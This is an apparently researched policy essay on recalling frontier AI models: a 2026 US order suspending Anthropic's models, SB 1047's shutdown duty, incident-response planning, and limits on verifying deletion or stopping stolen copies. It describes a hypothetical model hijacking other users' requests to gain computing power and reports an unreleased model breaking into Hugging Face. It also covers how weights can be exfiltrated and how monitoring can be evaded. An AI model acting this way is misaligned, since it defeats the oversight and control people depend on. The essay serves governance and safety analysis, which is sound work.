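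Anthropic's published promises go further than the terms of the letter. The company will give the government earlier access to its most capable models, share news of serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside computing power for government testing. An executive order of 2 June had already invited developers to cooperate voluntarily in this way, but Anthropic was now cooperating under the threat of another licence requirement. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce.

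Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July. The Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod found it working on Amazon's Bedrock service the same day, as it reported in *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). The suspension notice had been on Anthropic's status page for 19 days, according to Pingoru's *Is Anthropic down?*

### The is-informed letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main US law on exporting "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and technical knowledge as well as physical goods. BIS usually controls an item by adding it to a public list, so every exporter can see what needs a licence.

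An is-informed letter is much quicker. BIS writes privately to one company to say that a particular kind of export now needs a licence. The requirement binds the company immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally involves. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop American companies from supplying chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letters are often a first step towards a public rule.

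Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The second is section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

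Lawyers called the order unprecedented mainly because it went so far beyond those countries. Earlier letters had dealt with specific buyers, but this one applied to every foreign national, so a nurse in Toronto needed the same licence as an officer of Russian military intelligence. Mayer Brown accepts that the risk from foreign intelligence services had some basis in fact, given what the models could reportedly do, but knows of no earlier case in which BIS used that risk to justify a licence requirement for all foreigners. Commerce could answer that a spy can open an account from Toronto too, and that an online service cannot easily tell the two people apart. That is a reasonable argument for checking who the users are, but a weaker one for barring people whose identity Anthropic already knew, such as its own engineers. The letter of 26 June restored those engineers' access.

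BIS did not consult other departments before sending the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had been necessary, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review applications for export licences, but BIS doesn't need their agreement to send an is-informed letter. Kessler denied that the decision rested on a phone call from Amazon and said it followed from the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

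Kessler's answer explains the form of the order better than its legal basis. In their 18 June letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), the four members of Congress had noted that section 4817 requires an interagency process and public notice before Commerce identifies a technology as one to control, and had asked the narrower question of whether Commerce complied. An order issued as a letter may not need other departments' approval, but if it relies on section 4817, it presumably has to meet that section's conditions.

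### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Export law was written for things that move between places or people. When someone uses Fable 5, they type a question and get an answer, while the weights stay in a data centre. The order is lawful only if something in that exchange is an export.

The rules count some events inside the United States as exports. If a company shows controlled technology or source code (the version of a program that people write and read) to a foreign national in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". It requires a "release", meaning that the foreign national actually learns something about the technology.

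Rozenshtein considers three things that Commerce might be controlling. The weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself, but customers never receive them, so a control on the weights would affect only foreign employees who handle them. The second possibility is the model's outputs. "Technology" includes information needed to develop or use other controlled items, so an answer that explained how to build a cyber weapon might qualify. But that theory would support a ban on particular answers, and Lutnick named the models in his letter without listing any forbidden output.

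Commerce's own past statements weigh against the remaining argument, that access itself is an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives neither the underlying technology nor the source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks that power today. The opinions are better evidence of this than the bill, because legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt about existing law.

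Commerce's best argument is distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. A foreign laboratory could acquire much of a model's ability this way without access to the weights, and Anthropic has often complained that Chinese companies do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies with a comparison to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. An engineer can, with difficulty, work backwards from object code to something like the source code, yet the rules on deemed exports expressly exclude object code. The possibility of laborious extraction is therefore not enough to make something a release. This seems right for ordinary users, who ask far too few questions to copy a model. It is less convincing for a laboratory that sends millions of questions to copy one, but BIS could have aimed an order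 at such laboratories alone.

The same essay suggests that Anthropic could have invoked an exemption for software that is already widely available. This fits poorly with the argument that users never receive the software. The exemption would suit an open-weight model much better, so export law may be least useful against the models that are hardest to withdraw.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the order a week later, which gave the court little time to rule and probably left the company with little to sue over. Kessler told Congress in July that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", so the bureau evidently expects to be able to use them again.

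### Every known copy was in friendly hands

The order shows that a government can get a leading model withdrawn worldwide in an evening, even when hundreds of millions of people have access to it. The government had to write to only one company, because Anthropic controlled its own service and could ask its cloud partners to stop offering the models. About four hours after the letter arrived, AWS announced that it was doing so. Amazon was always likely to cooperate, since it had raised the alarm.

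Anthropic also had strong reasons to obey. It was preparing to go public, it faced criminal penalties if it refused, and it could expect to restore its models once the dispute ended. An order to destroy the weights would have harmed it far more, and it might have gone to court instead of complying the same night.

No copy of either model was known to exist outside the control of Anthropic and its partners, so nobody had to look for one. The letter would not have helped find one. A licence requirement works on a company that can be located and penalised, and someone who had stolen a model would be unlikely to apply for a licence. AWS could revoke access to Claude Fable 5 in its own catalogue, but a stolen copy on rented Amazon machines under another name would have kept running until someone recognised it.

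The repair that ended the dispute would not have worked on a stolen copy either. Anthropic's classifiers run alongside the model as separate systems, so a thief who had only the weights could run the model without them. A suspension gives a developer time to improve the safeguards on its own service, but anyone who already has the weights can still use the model during that time.

When Fable 5 went offline, customers kept the answers they had received from it over three days, including code and descriptions of software flaws. According to Semafor, US officials were also worried that Anthropic had given partners with close links to China access to Mythos, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. Ending a partner's access stops it from asking new questions, but the partner keeps anything it has already learned from the model.

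Government policy could make the next withdrawal more complicated. A national security memorandum issued a week before the letter, quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, says that no company should be able to disable an AI system that US national security staff depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If agencies obtain models on those terms, a letter to the developer will no longer stop every lawful copy, and the government will also have to order its own agencies to withdraw theirs.

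## The case for a shutdown duty limited to copies the developer holds

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in one evening because it and its partners held every known copy. Some people think the law should require every large developer to be able to withdraw the copies it controls, but should not make developers responsible for copies held by others. Scott Wiener took this position when he wrote SB 1047, and the bill's sponsors and the blogger thezvi defended it. O'Brien and colleagues had already argued in 2023 that developers should prepare to withdraw the models they control, but as advice to companies, not as a proposed law.

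### Why the duty stops where control stops

*An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 2024) sets out three principles for the bill, and the first is that its requirements should be reasonable and possible for developers to meet. Wiener therefore wrote that "shutdown requirements don't apply once models leave your control". A wider duty would also do little for safety. Some developers would break it, others would stop publishing models, and a court that found a breach could not order anything that would stop the copies already outside the developer's control.

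The limited duty still covers a great deal. As long as a closed model's weights are secure, nearly all users reach it through the developer or a cloud partner under contract. Switching off those services stops nearly all use at once, including use by criminals.

Supporters also want developers to prepare early, because software can do a lot of damage before a company decides how to respond. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. A company that has never practised a shutdown must first work out who may order one and which customers would be in danger without the model. Microsoft's chief technology officer said preparation helped the company reduce bureaucratic delays when it had to repair its Bing chatbot. Because this is one executive's account of a repair rather than a shutdown,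 the case for rehearsal rests mostly on experience in other industries, such as nuclear power and finance.

Finally, a company that withdraws a model loses revenue and may lose customers to a less cautious competitor, so its managers will find reasons to wait. That is harder if they have already written down what would make them act. SB 1047 would have required developers to describe those conditions in detail. As amended in August 2024, the bill would also have required them to publish their safety protocols, with some redactions, so outsiders could have complained if a company ignored its own conditions.

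At a town hall reported in Transformer's *Wiener*, Ari Kagan, speaking for one of the bill's sponsors, defended acting before any harm occurs. Kagan said that terrorism is already illegal, but that does not stop a terrorist group from using a powerful model, and a trial would come too late.

### How a developer would prepare

O'Brien and colleagues describe this preparation in much more detail than the bill. They expect testing before release to miss some dangers, partly because people keep finding new ways to use a model. For example, if a developer lets customers make more requests each hour, programs that let the model work through long tasks on its own may become practical for the first time, and criminals can use them too.

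Their framework has five kinds of response, which a developer can combine.

| Response | What the developer might do |
|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block one account or a whole group, or admit only approved customers |
| Limit the amount of use | Cap the number of requests, users or applications |
| Restrict abilities | Filter answers, reduce how much text the model can take in at once, or stop customers from training it further |
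| Restrict uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, or cut the model off from the web and other software |
| Shut down | Take the model off the market, cut the power, destroy the files, or bar its return until an independent review |

Responses milder than a full shutdown make it easier for a company to act early. A company whose only option is a full shutdown will hesitate, because hospitals or power companies may depend on the model. Anthropic lacked one such milder option in June 2026, when it could not block only foreign users.

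O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery, a sequence they adapted from computer security. In preparation, the longest stage, the developer lists the ways its model could cause a catastrophe and sets a threshold for each. For biological weapons, the threshold might be evidence that someone is using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. Once that threshold is met, the developer would call an emergency meeting, limit the model to safety-critical customers and move everyone else to an older one. To allow for this, contracts should exempt emergencies from any promise of minimum uptime and require customers in critical fields to have a fallback, which may be an older model, ordinary software or a human operator.

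The plan also has to specify who can act. O'Brien and colleagues point to the Andon cord, which any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line. Some decisions should be automatic because a person would be too slow. For example, a filter must block instructions for making a pathogen before the user sees them. O'Brien and colleagues class the removal of weights from the developer's systems as a similarly irreversible event.

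During monitoring, staff watch for signs that the model has crossed a threshold and sort real incidents from false alarms. Execution consists of containment, which limits the immediate damage, for instance by closing an account, and remediation, which fixes the cause and may mean changing the model and testing it again. During recovery, the developer decides whether the model can return to use, ideally with help from outside testers.

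One of their invented scenarios shows why the details matter. A model with internet access has been on the market for a week. Between one and two in the morning, about 15% of its answers have nothing to do with the questions, and over the next hour the figure rises to 30%. An automatic limit suspends the model for most customers once users have marked 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. By five o'clock the security team has found that the strange answers are all about biology and has concluded that someone hacked the service. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader consults the written plan and shuts the model down without asking anyone. The team later discovers that the model itself was hijacking other customers' requests to get more computing power, after a user had asked it to develop an antiviral drug.

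The leader in this story did not know the cause, but the plan allowed a shutdown anyway. The automatic limit worked less well than it seems to, because only about one in ten of the strange answers reached a person who could complain. The rest went to other software. If the company measured complaints against all answers, the limit would have tripped only when nearly a third of them were wrong. A developer that writes down its thresholds still has to choose ones its monitors can detect in time.

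Planning does not remove the commercial pressure. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers might pool the losses from a forced withdrawal, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs. A club would need rules to keep out careless members, who would gain the most from joining.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

Developers' safety policies focus on the decision to release a model. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with "High" capability, the lower of two danger levels, until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the upper level, "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. The deployment commitment would cover withdrawal if "deploy" includes keeping a model in service, which is a natural reading but one the company could dispute.

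OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting that policy because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had found that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face.

OpenAI has also written a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its obligations under SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, for the risk that a model will get around human oversight, some that it uses only internally. A promise to withdraw a dangerous model would be most binding in a document like this, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

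Anthropic's policy has moved away from fixed outcomes. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a section called "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling", which described one of two possible results of a safety assessment. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect in July, has no section of that name. Its main parts are recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance. Since April, the trust that helps govern Anthropic has been able to request an outside review of the risk reports. A critical review could embarrass Anthropic into withdrawing a model, but this is a weaker safeguard than a policy that states when a model must be withdrawn. Anthropic calls the policy a voluntary framework.

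Developers' actions are better evidence than these policies. In 2026, OpenAI described pausing a model built to work alone for very long periods. The company was using the model internally, under monitoring, when it saw unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed. It cut off access, wrote new tests, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access. O'Brien and colleagues recommend this sequence. The case was also an easy one, because the model had few users and no paying customers who would complain.

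### The objection from open-model developers

In 2024 the shutdown clause alarmed people who publish their models or build on published ones. The AI Alliance, a group that includes Meta and IBM, argued that companies have little or no control over a model after someone downloads it, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported. The Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li said the "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI. Brooks (2024), who was head of public policy at the model developer Stability AI, noted in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* that people had downloaded Meta's Llama 3 more than eight million times in a month, and that no developer could take back files held by millions.

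A decisive objection to a duty that covers every copy is that it would effectively ban open release, because a developer could comply only by never publishing the weights.

Supporters replied that the bill did not require developers to shut down released copies, and the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirms this. thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* argues that the bill favored developers of open models, contrary to what critics claimed, by giving them an exemption that nobody else had. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) adds that a developer could build the shutdown ability into the hardware that trains or runs the model, rather than into the model itself.

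The critics had some reason to be confused. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) mostly lists false claims about the bill, but it treats Li's claim as a harder case because the June wording left a gap, which the final amendments closed. Brooks, writing in late August, attributed the shutdown demand to earlier drafts and directed most of his criticism at other clauses.

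Those clauses were a more serious threat to open release. A developer had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor altered versions of it posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Brookings notes that people could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might well have found it careless to publish a dangerous model. Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, also argued that because anyone can cheaply retrain a published model for any purpose, nobody can show before release that it is safe, and a law that demands this blocks release altogether. He wanted to regulate only the systems that people build and run with a model, including those a developer runs internally. That would have spared open developers, but also let them publish a model they knew was dangerous.

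The narrowed text therefore answered the objection to the shutdown clause but did not resolve the larger dispute about open release. It also exposed a disagreement among people who favour a limited duty. It seems fair to excuse a developer from stopping a copy it cannot reach, but a developer that publishes its weights has chosen to give up that ability. Wiener accepted this and said the shutdown clause was friendlier to open developers than to closed ones. O'Brien and colleagues do not accept it. They treat control over access as a prerequisite for everything else they recommend, and want policymakers to explore whether to require it for high-risk models. Their position is more consistent, because a duty to be able to shut down a model means little if the developer can escape it by publishing the weights.

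### Whether the duty is empty after a theft

A stolen copy raises the opposite objection, that the shutdown duty does not cover it even though the developer did not choose to lose control and the thief may well be dangerous. Supporters concede these facts. thezvi wrote that humanity would be unable to shut down an open model if it ever needed to, which could be disastrous. A stolen model would be just as hard to shut down.

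The duty can still be useful after a leak. In another of their scenarios, someone leaks the weights of one company's model, and users use it to work out how to get past the safeguards on a second company's stronger model. The second company can't recall the leaked model, but it can take its own, more dangerous model offline until it has better defences. This helps only if the stronger model's weights are still secure, because a shutdown wouldn't stop a stolen copy.

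Supporters mainly reply that it is unfair to judge SB 1047's shutdown clause on its own, because other duties in the bill dealt with theft. The bill would have required developers to have protections for the weights in place before training began, including against "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded attackers such as foreign intelligence services. If the weights got out anyway, the bill's 72-hour reporting rule would have applied.

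The reply describes the bill accurately, but these duties had their own weaknesses. The bill required only reasonable security, so a developer could comply and still have a model stolen. Enforcement would often have come late. Calvin, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that after those amendments the state could seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk of it. Before any such harm or risk arose, the state could have asked a court to order a careless developer to improve its security, but Calvin acknowledges that the bar for such orders is high. Even a prompt report to the attorney general would not stop a copy from running.

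The reply is even weaker as a defence of California's current law, because SB 53 has neither the shutdown duty nor the prompt reporting of thefts that the supporters relied on.

The principle that a duty should match what a developer can do also supports requiring more than SB 1047 did. A developer that has lost its weights cannot switch off the stolen copy, but it knows what the model can do and which safeguards a thief could remove, and it has the original file for comparison. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that it alert government agencies and other companies immediately. SB 1047 required only the report to the state, although a developer can easily warn the people the thief is likely to attack.

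## The case that recall ends when the weights escape

A warning gives likely victims time to prepare, but the thief still has the model. Barnett doubts that anyone could reliably take it back, and concludes that governments should act before a dangerous model exists. *The Closing Window* lists 15 developments that could take away governments' power to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Barnett considers four reversible, including states refusing inspections, and six difficult to reverse. Barnett rates the other five almost impossible to reverse, including developing a catastrophically dangerous model, releasing one, and releasing a model that can keep itself running without human help.

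Development gets the same rating as release. If that is right, governments have a problem as soon as training ends, even if the weights never escape, because the developer can't prove that it has destroyed them. If the weights do escape, the developer also can't destroy every copy.

The argument also covers more models than the phrase "catastrophically dangerous" suggests. Barnett applies it to a model that could cause a catastrophe itself, one that could substantially help build such a model, and any model that someone could modify to do either. A model that is harmless to talk to but very good at AI research would qualify.

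### The argument, premise by premise

Barnett starts from the fact that a model's weights are an ordinary file, about a terabyte in size for the top open models. Copying the file leaves the original unchanged, so the developer won't find it missing after a theft. Compressing the file can make it easier to steal.

Training leaves many copies of a model, so a developer that decides to destroy it must first list where the copies are. An inspector who wants to verify the destruction has to start from the same list.

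Deleting every copy a developer has declared doesn't show that it declared them all. Inspectors can catch the developer cheating by finding an undeclared copy, but if they find none, they have learned only about the places they searched.

A government that can't be sure the model is gone could still try to stop people from running it, but Barnett considers controlling inference much harder than controlling training. A government that failed to prevent the training therefore can't expect to prevent the model's use later.

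### Why training is easier to restrict than inference

A company that trains a leading model needs so many chips that it has trouble hiding them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares how visible data centres are at different sizes, measured in H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers, which look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and has nothing distinctive on the outside.

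In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. The sample was small, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may do better. They also warn that a state might be able to hide a site of 10,000 chips or more.

Training runs last for weeks or months, so inspectors have many chances to notice one. But someone with a finished model can run it on a few chips for an hour and switch it off.

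Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a draft treaty based on this difference. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of SB 1047's threshold, and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using existing models. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

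That limit would make large secret training runs difficult, but it probably wouldn't stop someone from running a stolen model. Barnett thinks a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on a cluster too small for inspectors to monitor. If such a model existed, inspectors would have to find and watch much smaller groups of chips, and possibly even personal computers if the model were small.

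Barnett describes two ways to restrict inference on the chips that inspectors can reach. Inspectors could look for forbidden work, such as designing a biological weapon, or ensure that the chips run only approved models. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, finds problems with both. Users can disguise forbidden work so that screening software doesn't recognise it. A list of approved models is useful only if inspectors can verify which model a chip is running, which is difficult with today's proprietary hardware and software. The closest precedent is digital rights management, the software locks that media companies put on films and music, and Scher notes its poor record.

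Inference monitoring also has to cover every running copy, as Scher and Thiergart stress in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). A ban on running a particular model fails if even one unmonitored cluster has a copy, whereas a ban on large training runs can work despite many small unmonitored clusters, as long as nobody can combine them into a big one.

### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

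A proof of deletion would have to cover every place a copy could be, but each method that exists or is in development covers only one machine, one building or one period of time.

Inspectors would probably start with the developer's logs. A complete log would show each time someone copied the weights, but only from the day a trustworthy person installed it, and someone may be able to extract the weights through the hardware without creating an entry. Current chips don't provide such a log. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that the H100 has no sealed log and that whoever controls the host computer can reset or forge the chip's usage counters. As a substitute, they tested sending the chip puzzles of known difficulty and timing its answers, which arrive late if the chip is busy with other work. This method doesn't require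 trusting the hardware, but it reveals only how heavily someone is using the chip, and the researchers present their measurements as indications rather than proof.

Inspectors could also verify that the developer wipes its machines, using a test that computer scientists call a proof of secure erasure. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the inspector sends a device enough random data to fill its memory, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. A device that had secretly kept its old files would not have room for all the new data, so it would be unable to return some of the pieces. The inspector times each answer to check that the device isn't fetching missing pieces from a helper farther away.

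Bursuc and colleagues prove mathematically that this works if communication with the helper is slow enough. They designed it for cheap, low-power devices, and wiping an AI data centre this way would be a far bigger job. Even a perfect result would apply only to the machines tested, and an engineer could already have carried a copy out on a portable drive.

A better test of the same kind wouldn't help. Broadbent and Islam explained in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (2019) that nobody can prove that ordinary digital data has been deleted, because the holder can always copy it first. According to *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020), a certificate can show at most that the holder has deleted one copy.

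Data in quantum form is different, because no one can copy an arbitrary quantum state, and measuring a state disturbs it. Cryptographers have used this to design encrypted messages whose recipient can prove that it has given up any chance of reading them. They are still extending the idea, most recently in *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026). It is unlikely to help with AI models, because the guarantee applies to a message the recipient hasn't yet decrypted, and a developer normally needs the weights in readable form to run them.

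*ZK-APEX* (2025) describes a way for the holder of a model to prove, without revealing the weights, that they removed the influence of certain data as agreed. The method does not prove that they deleted the earlier version, which may still be on the device.

Secure hardware can give inspectors better evidence of what a machine is running. Nvidia's recent AI chips have a confidential-computing mode, which encrypts data while the chip works on it. In this mode, a chip can send a signed report that identifies its firmware and driver, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a matching report from the main processor that covers the software the machine loaded at launch. Proof that the model itself is the right one is further off; *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine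 Learning Models* (2025) lists hardware attestation as a feature of future Intel equipment. Monfared and colleagues add that researchers have already broken Nvidia's protections at low cost, and that Nvidia doesn't claim to stop advanced physical attacks. A state that owned the chips and wanted to cheat would be well placed to attempt such an attack.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that would issue a receipt for every job a chip ran. The receipts would have to add up to the data centre's full capacity, leaving no unexplained time to run anything else. A developer could then show that it hadn't run a forbidden model in that data centre all month, but a copy of the weights could still be in storage.

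Research since 2025 has therefore made more progress on showing what known chips are doing than on showing that no copy exists. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists verifying chips' workloads as unsolved too, along with preventing model theft.

All of this is harder when the developer hides a copy. A thief has to break in, find the weights and move a very large file out unnoticed, while the developer already has the file. The developer also owns the machines, writes the list of copies and employs the engineers whom the inspectors will interview, and it may have had months to act before the inspection. It has a motive, because a model powerful enough to ban is probably worth a great deal, and it may sincerely believe that the danger is exaggerated.

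That leaves people as the most promising source of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but that their value depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. Whistleblowers are therefore more likely to expose a secret training project, which needs a large staff, than a hidden copy of a finished model, which one person may be able to keep alone.

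### Securing the weights or not training the model

Governments that can't rely on recall can try to keep the weights from escaping, or try to keep the model from existing.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes testing models for dangerous abilities and making the weights of models that have them harder to steal, since a thief could often train the safeguards away. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) summarises another plan that relies on securing weights, *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks and colleagues. The plan also includes export controls on chips and threats by states to sabotage one another's most destabilising projects.

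Scher and Thiergart suggest confining a model's weights to a few data centres and letting another party check the security there, so that inspectors would know where every copy was running. They think this may be the only chance to monitor inference, but warn that protection against the most capable states could take many years to build.

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) address an attacker who controls a server and smuggles out the weights inside the model's ordinary answers. Their software checks whether the model would really have given those answers. They tested it on open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), far smaller than a one-terabyte model, and found that it added little to the cost of running them.

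Better security may come too late, however, because a developer can't test a model until it is at least partly trained. Scher also notes that no test can currently establish the upper limit of what a model can do. By the time the developer learns that a model needs the best protection, the weights may have spent weeks on less secure machines. Security against theft also doesn't stop a developer from secretly keeping a model it promised to destroy.

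Barnett would rather nobody trained such a model, and co-wrote the draft treaty with three others, so these are not independent endorsements. But the idea has wider support. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. Barnett and colleagues give the main reason for acting so early, which is that controlling dangerous AI after its development and deployment "may not be possible at all".

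Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under this policy the world would give up useful abilities, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could expose secrets. They also concede that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

A limit on training also becomes less effective over time. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 120 in four years at the lower rate, or about 170 in one year at the higher rate. The treaty would therefore also restrict AI research, which is harder to police than large data centres.

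The two policies are compatible, and Scher recommends both, with preventing development as the first line of defence and preventing spread as the second. The practical disagreement is over whether a company that trusts its security may keep training more capable models in the meantime. Barnett would want it to stop before reaching a dangerous one. It may already be too late for that in some cases. The treaty lets people keep using existing models on the assumption that none is catastrophically dangerous, but OpenAI has said its Astra model might have reached the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity.

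### How far the conclusion holds

Barnett's evidence mostly shows that nobody can verify a deletion, not that nobody can carry one out. A developer whose weights have never left its control can destroy every copy, and the model is then gone even if nobody believes it. This greatly helps a government worried about accidents or criminals, but it may do little for two rival governments, because a state that suspects the other of keeping the model has a reason to build its own. "Almost impossible to reverse" therefore describes the rivalry better than it describes the danger from the model itself.

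Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But missiles are much easier to count than copies of a file, so the precedent is more encouraging for inspecting data centres than for proving deletion.

Once the weights have escaped, the chance of recovering every copy depends heavily on how many people have them. Suppose a thief passes them to five people. The police search each person's machines and are 90% sure in each case that no other copy exists. If the cases are independent, the chance that the police missed no copies is about 59%. With 50 people it falls to about half of one percent, and after a public release with thousands of downloads it is effectively zero. Recovering the weights after a small private theft is therefore worth attempting, but the authorities should still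 prepare in case they missed a copy.

A government may also accept less than certainty. Barnett accepts that the analysis is less useful to governments that will tolerate lower assurance and lower safety. Scher and Thiergart want checks that would, for example, make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long, and they think weaker checks can still be useful in combination. A similar approach could work for hidden copies, because someone who has to avoid monitored chips and can't advertise the model or trust many people with it will get much less use out of it than a company with millions of customers.

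The value of that restriction depends on the type of harm. Scher guesses that outlawing frontier AI research would cut the effort spent on it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. A cut of that size would greatly slow research, because research takes many people. Deleting 99 of every 100 copies of a model could also reduce fraud, since fraud depends partly on how many criminals have the model. It would give much less protection against a model that can help design a pathogen, because one remaining copy could be enough to cause a pandemic.

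## The case for stopping outside copies through clouds, hosts and chips

A copy of a dangerous model is harmless while it sits on a disk. To use it, someone needs electricity, chips with enough memory and usually a network connection, and most of these come from companies that a government can identify and fine. People who favour this approach want to make a stolen copy hard to run, especially on a large scale, and don't expect to get the file back.

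O'Brien and colleagues sketch the idea in an appendix to their advice for developers, drawing on unpublished work by Lennart Heim, who studies how governments can regulate AI through computing hardware. They say most AI services, particularly large ones, run on hardware that cloud companies own. Renting is usually cheaper than owning a few machines, and a big model needs more memory than one chip has. The memory argument has weakened since 2023 because newer chips have much more memory.

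### What a cloud company can do

A cloud company already records how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because it bills for them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it report these figures and check the identity of higher-risk customers, such as a new customer who rents more than 1,000 chips for three months. Police would be able to contact each company directly. If they traced an attack to a model running on a company's machines, the company could cut off the customer's access. Tracing an attack takes forensic work, though hidden marks in a model's answers might help.

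They compare this to how authorities deal with websites that sell illegal drugs. The people behind such a site often stay anonymous, but the authorities can shut down its servers. The comparison fits a stolen model offered to the public better than one a small group uses privately, because a drug site has to be open to strangers, so the police can find it by looking.

Section 22604 of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have made some of these measures compulsory. The operator of a computing cluster would have had to collect a customer's name, contact details, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer meant to train a covered model. It would also have had to log the internet addresses the customer connected from, keep records of its checks for seven years, and be able to promptly shut down any hardware the customer was using to train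 or run models. A first violation would have carried a fine of up to $50,000, which is very little for a company that owns such a cluster.

None of these duties applied unless a customer used enough hardware to train a covered model. A thief who rented a few servers to run a stolen model would not have triggered even the identity check. The bill's drafters were mainly worried about someone training a dangerous new model in secret, and the threshold made sense for that purpose.

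The newest federal rule, a BIS rule on remote access to AI chips that took effect on 19 November 2026, also applies only to large customers. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop foreign companies from getting around chip controls by renting hardware in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule applies worldwide, including when a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days to get a licence.

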